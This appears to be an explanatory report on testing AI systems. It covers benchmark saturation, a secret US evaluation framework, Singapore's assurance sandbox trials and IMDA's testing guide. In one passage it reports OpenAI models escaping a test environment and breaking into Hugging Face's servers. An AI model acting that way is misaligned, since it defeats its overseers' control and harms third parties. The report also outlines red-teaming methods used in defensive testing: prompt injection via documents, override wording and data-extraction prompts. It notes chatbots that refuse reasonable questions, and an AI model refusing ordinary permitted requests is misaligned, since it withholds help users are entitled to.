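A test can stop being useful without any leak. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models score too close together to distinguish and are near the highest score that seems achievable. They studied 60 text benchmarks and compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

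saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with random error. The researchers classed saturation as high when the index was 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated.

That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that very large tests wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose the top model scores 90 percent and the fifth 88 percent on 10,000 questions. Treating the test as if it had 100 questions gives a standard error of 4.4 points and an index of about 0.82, which counts as high. With all 10,000, the standard error is 0.44 points, the gap is 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18 percent of the benchmarks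 stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so the study's ranking of tests by saturation is more reliable than its count of saturated tests.

The index also takes the best existing score as the ceiling. If the top five models all scored around 20 percent, the index could count the benchmark as saturated, even though better models' scores might later spread out again. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call it stagnation.

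Older tests were somewhat more saturated. The saturated share rose from 42.9 percent of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, but when the researchers considered several factors together, age and test size were the two most consistent. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula includes the standard error, so more questions lower the index. Using larger tests is still good practical advice, since they can detect smaller differences.

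Akhtar and colleagues also concluded that private test sets don't prevent saturation, but their sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a benefit. If two of the four had been saturated, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true saturation rate would run from 7 to 93 percent. Privacy keeps leaked answers from inflating scores, but models can still saturate a private test by mastering the task.

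Saturation may be good news if the test is sound. A hospital may be glad that every leading model can read an appointment letter correctly. The hospital can keep using the test to reject bad models, but it needs another test to choose among good ones.

### Secret tests with secret rules

The US government has a testing programme whose tests and rules are hidden from outsiders. On 2 June 2026, an executive order directed agencies to create a classified benchmarking process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to such models up to 30 days before anyone else. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the tests as assessing whether models can carry out cyberattacks.

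The White House said in early August that it had finished its AI framework, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). One official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the rules, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. It doesn't ask for the classified benchmarks or the thresholds.

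The complaint gives practical reasons for wanting this information. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Companies and independent evaluators then worked on preventing similar incidents, but they couldn't know whether the government's review covered such incidents or whether its requirements conflicted with their own safeguards. Companies outside the programme also couldn't find out why they had been left out. These are a plaintiff's arguments, but they describe the duplicated work that shared testing is meant to reduce.

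By mid-September the government had sent 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides then narrowed the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) explains that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. They included a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and 28 records that identified trusted partners. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

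The government argued that releasing some of the records could gravely damage national security, and that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. The national security argument is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, unless the framework has since been classified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by early November.

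The good reasons for hiding questions that test a model's ability to hack don't automatically justify hiding the rules around the test. AILuminate keeps its official prompts secret while publishing its hazard categories and grading scale. A government could similarly explain what its tests cover, who runs them and what happens to a model that exceeds a threshold. It might still need to withhold the exact threshold, since a developer could otherwise tune a model to score just below it.

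### Choosing an arrangement and retiring a test

A test's creators should choose an arrangement based on what a stranger could do with the items. If the items could help someone cause serious harm, hosted testing with public rules and outside reviewers is best. If a stranger could only use them for training, the choice depends on how much anyone gains from a high score. When buyers or regulators compare scores, the creators should write one pool of items and randomly divide it into an open practice set and a hidden official set. When nobody gains much from a high score, as when researchers are looking for faults in their own models, the creators should publish everything. On-request access suits items that are mildly sensitive or that the creators can't license to everyone.

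The hidden set has to be large enough to reveal a leak. If the open and hidden sets are the same size, detecting the 8-point gap in the first example at three standard errors takes about 640 items in each set. Detecting a gap between 62 and 60 percent takes about 10,700 in each. A small organisation that can't write that many can detect only large leaks, and should say so when it publishes scores.

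Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding when to revise or retire a test before releasing it. A workable rule is to stop ranking models by an open test when any of these things happens:

- The gap between open and hidden scores exceeds three standard errors for several models, and an older model shows that the hidden items aren't harder.
- The best models' scores are within random error of each other and close to the highest score possible once faulty items are removed.
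- An audit finds that faulty items could change scores by more than the differences between the models people are comparing.

SWE-bench Verified met the last condition, since its 82 faulty tasks were worth 16.4 points and the best score had risen by only 6 points in half a year. Sometimes replacing the bad items and releasing a new version is enough. When an operator retires a hidden set, it should publish the items unless they are dangerous, because contamination no longer matters once nobody uses the test to rank models, and outsiders can then check whether the old scores were reliable.

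## Running a sandbox trial with real applications

A sandbox trial begins with one product that an organisation already uses or plans to release, and the participants look for tests that suit it. SWE-bench and AILuminate, by contrast, set the same tasks for every system. Singapore has published case studies of 30 applications. The first 17 come from a pilot that the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised between February and May 2025. The foundation has run a sandbox since July 2025.

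### From application to case study

The AI Verify Foundation now runs each trial in five steps. Deployers and testing firms apply, and the organisers decide whom to admit. The organisers then introduce deployers to testers with suitable aims, and each pair negotiates its own commercial terms. Next, the pair agrees on which risks to test and how to measure them. The tester runs the tests, and within three months the pair writes a case study, which the organisers publish.

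Agreeing on the risks can be harder than running the tests. In the pilot, some pairs started from a long list of known AI risks and rated how much each one mattered for the product. Others started from the concerns of the deployer and of the people the product would affect. The AI Verify Foundation found the second approach faster, but a deployer that uses it may later have to justify its choices to a regulator.

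The pair also has to choose a way to measure each risk. Changi Airport worried that its chatbot would turn away reasonable questions, so its testers measured what share of the refused requests the chatbot should have answered. The pair should set the pass mark before testing starts. If nobody has set a limit and a chatbot books the wrong appointment in 4 percent of test conversations, the deployer can easily decide afterwards that 5 percent is acceptable.

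| Step | Deployer and tester see | Organisers see | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Their own submissions | All submissions | Nothing |
| Matching | Each other's aims and terms | Aims and preferences | Nothing |
| Agreeing risks and metrics | Whatever the deployer shares about the product | The risks and the test design | Nothing yet |
| Testing | Outputs and scores | No scores, unless a participant asks to share them | Nothing |
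| Publication | Everything above | The case study | The case study, without scores |

In five of the 17 pilot trials, confidentiality, privacy or security rules caused difficulties by limiting testers' access to data, to the instructions given to the model and sometimes to the application itself. The deployer and tester should therefore agree on access before agreeing on the test plan, because the tester can't check an intermediate step that the deployer won't reveal.

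### The pilot's 17 applications

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out five ground rules for the pilot. The application had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound). It had to be live or intended to go live, which excluded mere demonstrations. The exercise had to consist of technical tests, so a review of company procedures didn't qualify. The tests had to cover the application as well as the underlying model. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

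The organisers chose not to see the test results. They wanted to learn how deployers thought about risk, how testers designed and ran the tests, and what went wrong.

The pilot brought together 17 deployers and 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Germany, the UK and the US. Five of the organisations counted as deployers were developers that intended to sell the application to other businesses. One testing firm, Ragas, gave advice but did not test an application.

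Of the 17 applications, nine were in full use, seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve were for staff and five were for the public or customers. In 12 of the 17, a person checked or acted on the output. Accuracy was the most common concern, and testers examined it in 15 applications.

| Source of test cases | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of unusual situations | 10 | Guardrails AI invented types of traveller and generated their questions for Changi Airport's chatbot |
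| Data specific to the application | 9 | Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot |
| Red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal trade secrets |
| Standard benchmarks | 5 | AIDX ran general content safety benchmarks on a public health chatbot |

The figures add up to 31 because many testers combined methods. Testers used benchmarks least, because these suited only general risks, such as toxic language or insecure code. No public benchmark could show whether a bank's chatbot had correctly read the bank's own documents. A shared test suite would have saved these pairs some work on general risks, but they would still have had to write most of their accuracy tests.

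Most testers used both people and language models to judge the outputs. According to the text of the AI Verify Foundation's report, 14 trials used model judges and 13 used human reviewers, but the report's table reverses these numbers. Either way, at least ten of the 17 trials must have used both. Fixed rules were used in ten trials according to the text and nine according to the table.

In many trials, the deployer and tester together spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few trials took hundreds of hours. Choosing the risks and methods took much of the available time. Ten testers relied on their own platforms, which were difficult to install inside a deployer's network at short notice. They could still work from outside if the deployer opened a connection to the application or sent them suitably anonymised inputs and outputs.

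The most common problem, in 13 of the 17 trials, was finding or generating realistic test data, including rare situations and attacks. Many products were too new to have much history, and old records often needed fresh labels from an expert before a program could use them. Five trials had trouble with access to the application or its speed, four had no view of its intermediate steps, four needed more time from experts, and three got inconsistent results when they repeated a test.

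### What a few hundred test cases can detect

Most testers used a few hundred cases, although two used tens or even hundreds of thousands. If a failure has probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 tests reveal a failure | Tests needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
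| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

A few hundred test cases can expose common faults, which may be enough for an internal search tool, but they are unlikely to reveal a rare failure that could injure a patient. In a guest article in the pilot report, Guardrails AI estimates that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence. It actually takes about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts give only a 63 percent chance of seeing such a failure.

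The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Software can produce 30,000 prompts by rewording 50 questions, but if the application handles those 50 well, most of the rewordings add little information. Testers should count the different situations they covered as well as the prompts they sent.

### The facts behind a hospital's advice

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, used a language model to summarise reports of colonoscopies and tissue examinations. The application extracted eight facts, such as the number and size of any growths, and then recommended follow-up based on guidelines from a US group of medical societies. The hospital hoped to use it widely without having a person check every summary.

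The hospital already had automatic quality scores for the summaries from a popular open-source tool, but wasn't sure it could rely on them. A general measure like this may give every statement equal weight, even though a wrong count of growths can make the whole summary useless. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe built a more detailed test.

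The hospital first changed its instructions to the model so that the application listed the eight facts separately, in a form that software could read. Medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe then turned the guidelines into a program that could work out the recommendation for any set of facts. The partners planned five tests.

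| Test | Comparison | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | The application's facts with the experts' facts | The model misread the report |
| B | The application's advice with the experts' advice | An error at any stage |
| C | The application's facts with one another | Contradictory facts, such as no adenomas (a type of growth) but a size for the largest one |
| D | The application's advice with the guideline program's | The model misapplied the guidelines, or the program was incomplete |
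| E | The experts' answers with one another | A mistake in the answer key |

SoftServe found cases in which the advice was right although a fact was wrong. Test B alone would have missed these errors. Suppose a guideline calls for an early return visit if a patient has either one large adenoma or at least five small ones. A patient has one large adenoma and six small ones, but the model counts only three small ones. The advice is still right because of the large adenoma, so the application passes test B and fails test A. The same counting error would produce the wrong advice for a patient with six small adenomas and no large one.

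Even a low error rate on each fact can leave many reports with a mistake. If the application got each of the eight facts right 97 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all eight right in only 78 percent of reports (0.97⁸). In 100 reports, about 22 would contain a wrong fact. If 15 of those still led to the right advice, test B would show 93 percent accuracy and miss the factual errors in those 15 reports. These numbers are invented because the hospital and SoftServe did not disclose the real scores.

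The first version of the guideline program also left out some unusual cases, so when the program and the application disagreed, an expert had to work out which was wrong. The partners never ran test E during the pilot, so mistakes in the answer key could also have affected the results. The case study says that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. But the one-at-a-time method seems to have produced the machine-readable answer key, and the case study doesn't explain what independent standard showed it to be better.

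The work took about 30 hours, less than most pilot trials, and cost little in model fees. SoftServe suggested that the application quote the report text behind each fact, so that a reviewer could check it quickly, and send uncertain cases to a person.

A hundred reports are too few to justify removing human checks. Even if the application had made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence, or 30 wrong summaries for every 1,000 patients. The partners also concluded that 100 documents couldn't capture the variety of real reports.

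Other deployers can copy this method if a fixed rule determines the answer from the facts, as in checking whether someone qualifies for a benefit. It is much less useful for a chatbot that offers emotional support, because no program can work out the one correct reply.

### The sandbox since July 2025

The continuing sandbox opened on 7 July 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keeps most of the pilot's rules, but allows exceptions for image, video and voice applications that use older techniques. Each trial must also teach the organisers something new. In July 2025 this could mean an AI agent, an industry missing from the pilot, a risk such as data leaks, or testing on a larger scale. Testing firms must demonstrate technical skill and understand how testing an application differs from testing a model.

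Participants must publish their industry and use case, the application's design, the risks they considered, the test design, the methods and tools, the practical problems, and the effort involved. They also explain how they decided what counted as a good or bad result, but they don't publish the results. IMDA offers testing guidance called the Starter Kit, and participants who leave out parts of it are asked to explain why.

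The organisers charge nothing for advice or introductions, though testers may charge the deployer. In 2025 the organisers were working towards paying part of those fees, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. The sandbox supplies no computing environment, so the tests run on the deployer's or tester's systems. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) confirms that participation brings no regulatory approval. Singapore's regulators may observe a trial unless the participant refuses.

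By May 2026, the programme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot, because the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 case studies for 2025 and 13 for 2026. The continuing sandbox had therefore added 13 applications in about ten months, compared with the pilot's 17 in about four months.

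The new applications included a legal research tool, an accounting agent, a voice program for training medical students, and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Three pilot deployers also returned, including Changi General Hospital with a chatbot that helps junior doctors look up treatment guidelines.

One aim of the programme is to help a market for independent testing grow. Three deployers returned, which is a good sign because they presumably found the first trial worth the effort. The testers changed less, as firms from the pilot tested 12 of the 13 new applications and Dynamo AI was the only new tester. AIDX and Knovel Engineering tested three applications each.

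In May 2026 Singapore also announced a programme to accredit AI testing firms that can show they are competent, which may help a deployer choose one. The programme will not certify the applications those firms test.

A trial of hiring software shows how much harder agents can be to test. Savos, from impress.ai, scores job applications and interviews candidates by chat without a person supervising the conversation. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, the interview feature had no interface for outside testing, and testers could reach it only by logging in to a session. Each reply also depended on the conversation so far, which made it difficult to restart an interview from the same point. Impress.ai and its tester, Asenion, had to write software to connect their systems.

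Impress.ai spent about 100 hours on the trial and Asenion about 120, with weekly meetings over four months. Configuration and connection work took roughly 70 of the 220 hours, and reporting took another 40. A developer can avoid some of this work by building a test interface from the start.

In each risk category, Asenion attacked the interview feature until an attack succeeded or until it could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was no more than 1 percent, which takes 299 independent attacks without a success. Stopping at the first success saves money when a single failure is unacceptable. But it gives a poor estimate of how common the failure is, so it's hard to tell later whether a repair has made the application somewhat safer. The case study doesn't report how many attacks Asenion ran or whether any succeeded.

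### When a regulator takes part

In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises the trial and may give participants some legal protection. Andrews, in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, uses the term for Singapore's programme, but it doesn't fit well, because Singapore offers no approval and lets participants exclude regulators. Datasphere Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) tracks 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, which may also offer very different things despite sharing a label.

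The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year moved it to 2 August 2027, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

A company that joins an EU sandbox agrees on a plan with the authority, which then supervises the work. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, companies that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are protected from administrative fines for breaking the Act. They remain liable for any harm to other people. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. This is much more valuable to a company with legal doubts than a Singapore case study, but the authority also learns what went wrong.

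The 2026 amendment simplified the paperwork for trials that include tests in real conditions by making the plan for those tests part of the main sandbox plan. It also allows the European Union's AI Office to open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as a product that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Smaller companies will get priority.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, runs a programme called AI Live Testing. Its second cohort has eight participants, including Barclays, Experian, Lloyds Banking Group and UBS. The FCA supports them together with Advai, a British firm that was also a tester in Singapore's pilot. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026) reports that testing began in April 2026 and will finish by the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation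 in the first quarter of 2027, so it's too early to judge what this cohort has achieved.

A regulator's involvement doesn't guarantee independent testing. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock for medical devices that use AI. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* covers the pilot, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025. In the second phase, the MHRA helped choose the questions and advised on methods, but the companies carried out all the tests and wrote their own case studies, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. Singapore's trials, by contrast, have an independent tester but don't necessarily involve a regulator.

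A deployer that wants to find faults should probably choose a trial like Singapore's. A deployer that doesn't know how the law applies to its product needs a regulator who can answer that. Some need both, and they could bring an outside tester into a regulatory sandbox if its rules allow.

### Why the scores stay private

Deployers have good reasons to keep scores private. A published failure could scare off customers or help someone sue, and a description of a successful attack could help criminals repeat it. Test data may also contain patients' records or trade secrets. Some testers in the pilot also didn't want to reveal too much about their methods, especially their attacks, which competitors could copy.

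Confidentiality also affects who joins. A firm that suspects its product is faulty might stay away if the results went straight to IMDA, a government authority, yet such firms may have the most to learn from a trial. If organisers insist on publishing scores, they could end up with fewer trials, all of them on products whose owners expect them to pass.

The drawback is that outsiders can't tell how any application performed. The figure of 30 tested applications includes any that failed badly. The foundation also publicizes participants on its website and at events. A buyer considering a product that has been through the sandbox should ask the deployer for the results, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

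Some evidence suggests that participants use what they learn. Standard Chartered, which tested a tool for writing emails to wealthy clients, told Andrews that the trial let it compare its own approach with outsiders' methods. In autumn 2025 the bank was still piloting the tool while acting on the lessons. But this is the bank's own account, and without scores from before and after the changes, nobody else can check whether the tool improved.

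Organisers could publish more without exposing anyone. Each pair could privately report how many serious faults the tester found, which method found them, and how many the deployer fixed before release. The organisers could then publish the totals. For example, they might report that testers found serious faults in 18 of 30 applications and that deployers fixed 14 of those 18 (invented figures). These totals would show whether trials are worth the money. Totals for each method would also show whether red-teaming finds more faults than simulation, which readers can't learn from 30 separate case studies without scores.

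### How far the lessons carry

The participants volunteered, so they may differ from other deployers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 applications have a serious fault. If owners of sound applications join a trial 20 percent of the time and owners of faulty ones 5 percent of the time, the trial gets 180 sound applications and 5 faulty ones. Only 2.7 percent of those tested are faulty, compared with 10 percent of all applications. Even if the trial published every score, the market would look much safer than it is.

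The practical lessons may also be skewed because firms volunteered for the trial, though it is hard to say in which direction. Volunteers may be better organised than most firms, in which case more than 13 in 17 deployers elsewhere would struggle to find test data. Or they may have joined because they lacked test data, in which case the share elsewhere would be lower. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would run from about 53 to 90 percent.

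Advice to build a test interface early or set aside time for experts probably applies to almost any product, but testing methods depend more on the subject. Resaro tested LawNet AI, a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law, and found that general methods for generating test data didn't suit legal questions. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* explains that newer court decisions can replace older ones and that a small change in the wording of a question can change the right answer. A tester who reused the same method for medical questions would have to check for similar problems again.

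The sandbox organisers favour new kinds of trial, which makes it harder to find out which lessons apply beyond a single trial. If every trial has to add something new, they have little reason to repeat one to check a result from a single hospital or bank. They could reserve a few places for repeats, in which a second firm tests the same application without seeing the first firm's findings. Participants in the pilot wanted standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, but PRISM Eval attacked it while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travellers, so their work couldn't show whether two firms doing the same job would get the same result.

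## Fitting shared tests to a particular application

A deployer that doesn't join a sandbox trial has to work out alone which shared tests suit its product. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide to choosing tests for text applications, such as chatbots and summarising tools. It draws on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies.

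### What a model's score leaves out

Language models sometimes invent facts, and how much this matters depends on the product. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that makes up a refund policy. If the chatbot can also act on requests, it might pay the wrong refund or report a refund it never paid.

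A test of the model alone doesn't cover the parts that a developer adds. The application may search the company's documents and give the model the wrong page, or a filter may block an ordinary question. Further training on company data can weaken the model's safeguards. But a good filter can also make an application safer than its model, so the application may score higher or lower than the model alone. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) adds that tolerance for error varies, since a hospital can accept far fewer invented facts than an office help desk.

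A general benchmark can penalise correct behaviour. A shop's chatbot should decline questions about US history, so it would get most of MMLU wrong. Another benchmark, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. IMDA warns that an application may refuse them simply because they are off topic.

Deployers can still reuse a lot of a shared test.

| Part of the test | What a deployer can keep | What usually has to change |
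|---|---|---|
| Method | The steps, such as splitting an answer into claims and checking each one | The reference answers |
| Attack patterns | Wording that tries to override the application's instructions | What the attacker is trying to obtain |
| Scoring code | Exact matching, counting, the software that runs a model judge | The judge's criteria |
| Items | Prompts about harms that most societies recognise | Questions about the company's products, rules and customers |

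Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots in Southeast Asia, wrote 68 questions about sensitive subjects such as race and religion for its pilot trial. Its tester, AIDX, used language models to turn them into 680 prompts and combined these with ten attack techniques. The techniques would work on almost any chatbot, but the original questions depended on Fourtitude's knowledge of the region.

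### Five risks and ten benchmarks

In IMDA's three-step procedure, the deployer identifies the relevant risks and sets thresholds, then tests the application's outputs and components, and finally assesses the results.

To identify risks, the deployer lists the ways people will use the product, checks which of five common risks apply to each use, and judges how serious those risks are. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from bills and invoices, ranked wrong figures as its top risk. It also worried that someone might trick the software into reporting zero emissions, and that clients' data might leak.

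IMDA recommends ten benchmarks for three of the five risks.

| Risk | Recommended benchmarks | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Facts about Singapore, Singapore's law, facts about Southeast Asia | All in development |
| Bias in decision making | None | |
| Undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with crimes | AILuminate, plus versions for Singapore and Southeast Asia | AILuminate available, the others in development |
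| Data leakage | None | |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which try to override safeguards | AILuminate Jailbreak, PINT, CyberSecEval 4, BIPIA | Jailbreak in development, the others available |

Only four of the ten tests were available when the guide came out, and none of those four measures accuracy, the most common concern in the pilot.

The available attack benchmarks also need adapting. CyberSecEval's test changes the developer's instructions to the model, so it suits models better than finished applications. BIPIA hides instructions in web pages and documents to see whether an application obeys them. A deployer can plant similar instructions in the kinds of files its own product reads.

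### Why bias and leakage have no common benchmark

People disagree about what makes a decision fair, and the same tool can meet one definition and fail another. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
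| Unqualified applicants recommended | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All applicants recommended | 45 of 100 (45%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Recommended applicants who are qualified | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

Qualified applicants are equally likely to be recommended in either group, and so are unqualified applicants. But group B's recommendation rate is 53 percent of group A's. Under the US four-fifths rule, a figure below 80 percent is a possible sign of bias that calls for investigation. The tool's recommendations are also less reliable for group B. A common benchmark would have to choose one definition of fairness for everyone, and IMDA points out that no tool can satisfy all of them at once.

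The method of testing for bias is easier to share. Asenion tested a Taiwanese firm's interview-scoring tool by creating imaginary candidates who gave identical answers but differed in sex and race. Any consistent difference in their scores would have to come from sex or race. Another deployer could use the same method with its own questions.

Leakage depends on what data an application can reach and who is asking. A bank's internal tool may properly show an employee a client's account number, but the same reply to a stranger on the public website would be a serious breach. No public benchmark contains the bank's client records, so the bank can plant fake records and try to extract them using published prompt formats, such as a half-completed form with the email address left blank for the model to fill in. It should do so in every language its customers use. In the pilot, Vulcan found that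 the safeguards on a manufacturer's chatbot could work in English but fail in Chinese.

### What a Moonshot grade means

Project Moonshot is the AI Verify Foundation's open toolkit for running these tests, and the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to use it. The user connects an application, picks a set of tests called a cookbook, provides access to a judge model if the tests need one, and chooses how many prompts to run. Moonshot then produces a report and a file with every prompt, response and score.

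It also converts the final score into a grade from A to E. The grades help users compare applications or versions, but under the instructions, users decide for themselves what is acceptable, so an A does not mean the application has passed. An A may also be based on only a few prompts, because the user chooses how many to run. An application that fails a fifth of the time has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting through ten prompts without a failure.

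A cookbook's tests can cover less than its name suggests. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists two tests under hallucination, MMLU and a set of 276 questions about Singapore. The only test under data disclosure is AILuminate's 100 privacy prompts, which IMDA says don't directly test for leakage. A chatbot could refuse all 100 prompts and still reveal a customer's address when someone asks for it by order number.

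Users should also check which version they are running. The cookbook page describes only four risks, leaving out bias. It lists version 3 of CyberSecEval's attacks, although the January guide says Moonshot has version 4.

### Setting limits before the test

IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because the same error rate can be tolerable in one product and dangerous in another. If 1 percent of answers are wrong, users of a poetry tool will hardly notice, but a tool that answers 1,000 questions a day about medicine doses will get ten wrong.

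IMDA recommends a limit of zero for the worst failures. If even one test response helps with terrorism or encourages self-harm, the developer has to fix the problem and test again. Passing shows only that the application handled the known cases.

When there is no obvious absolute limit, a deployer can compare the application with the staff who do the job now, a similar product, the underlying model or the previous version. This is practical, but matching a poor reference point, such as a poor previous version, doesn't show that the application is good enough.

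Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines both kinds of limit. It has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95 percent of responses to be safe, so an agency that ran every prompt could pass with 80 unsafe responses. The service's developers accept some failures because most users are harmless and no application can resist every ingenious attack, but they require an investigation of any failure that could seriously mislead citizens.

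IMDA advises setting limits before testing, but a deployer may change them later if it documents good evidence for the change. For example, it might accept more errors after adding a human check, or tighten a limit because failures turned out to be more harmful than expected.

### Testing outputs, then components

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test of the search assistant that Singapore Airlines offers on its public website. The assistant searches the airline's documents and uses a language model to write an answer from what it finds. The airline and Resaro decided that wrong or incomplete answers were the main remaining risk, because bad advice about travel requirements could have serious consequences.

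The test set contained 2,800 questions. About two thirds were entirely synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own test questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms. A language model split each answer and each reference answer into separate claims, and a judge model compared the two sets of claims.

Suppose the reference answer to a baggage question has four claims, and the assistant's answer has five, of which three are correct. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is 3/5, or 60 percent. Its recall, the share of the reference claims that it includes, is 3/4, or 75 percent. The F1 score combines them:

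F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

This number doesn't show whether the assistant got the weight limit or a trivial detail wrong. Resaro suggests counting important claims more heavily in future tests.

The score also doesn't show where an error began, so Resaro tested the components separately. It measured whether the search found the necessary documents, whether it returned irrelevant ones, and whether the documents supported the claims in the answer. These results help identify the right fix, since rewriting the model's instructions probably won't help if the search missed the right document, and better search won't help if the search found it but the model didn't use it.

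IMDA recommends testing components even when the outputs look good, because a right answer can hide an earlier error, as it did in Changi General Hospital's trial.

The deployer should break the results down by topic and read the failures, because an application with 99 percent accuracy may have all its errors in the one topic where they could hurt someone.

### How many tests a claim needs

If an application passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 tests, this is about 1 percent. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and the deployer would need 473 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 percent.

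Solving the equation for n gives the number of tests needed for a chosen level of confidence C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

It takes about 92,000 tests to have a 99.99 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. IMDA's guide repeats the pilot report's mistaken figure of 10,000, so a deployer that followed it would be far too confident that its tests would reveal such a failure. The error may have arisen because 10,000 tests produce one such failure on average.

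Few deployers can run 92,000 tests of each risk, especially if people have to check the answers. The assurance company DNV works on the same problem for robots and other physical systems. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* proposes finding the conditions where failures are likely, concentrating tests there, and then calculating the overall failure rate.

A company deploying a chatbot could add tests for a situation where it suspects the chatbot fails. Suppose 1 percent of customer questions are about orders that combine a voucher with a partial return, and the chatbot gets 1 percent of those wrong. That is one failure in every 10,000 questions overall. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one such failure would take about 300 questions about this situation, or about 30,000 customer questions chosen at random. But the company has to suspect the situation first,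 and the 300 tests give no upper bound on the failure rate for other questions.

### A shop's chatbot, from risks to release

This example and all its results are invented. An online electronics shop wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, returns and guarantees. The chatbot searches the shop's help pages and can look up orders, but it can't pay refunds. The shop expects 5,000 refund questions a month.

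The shop decides that wrong answers and leaks of customers' details are the most serious risks. Because the chatbot makes no decisions about people, a small bias test is enough. The shop runs 50 pairs of questions that differ only in the customer's name and finds no problem. It writes down limits for the other tests before running them.

| Test | Shared part | Local part | Limit | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
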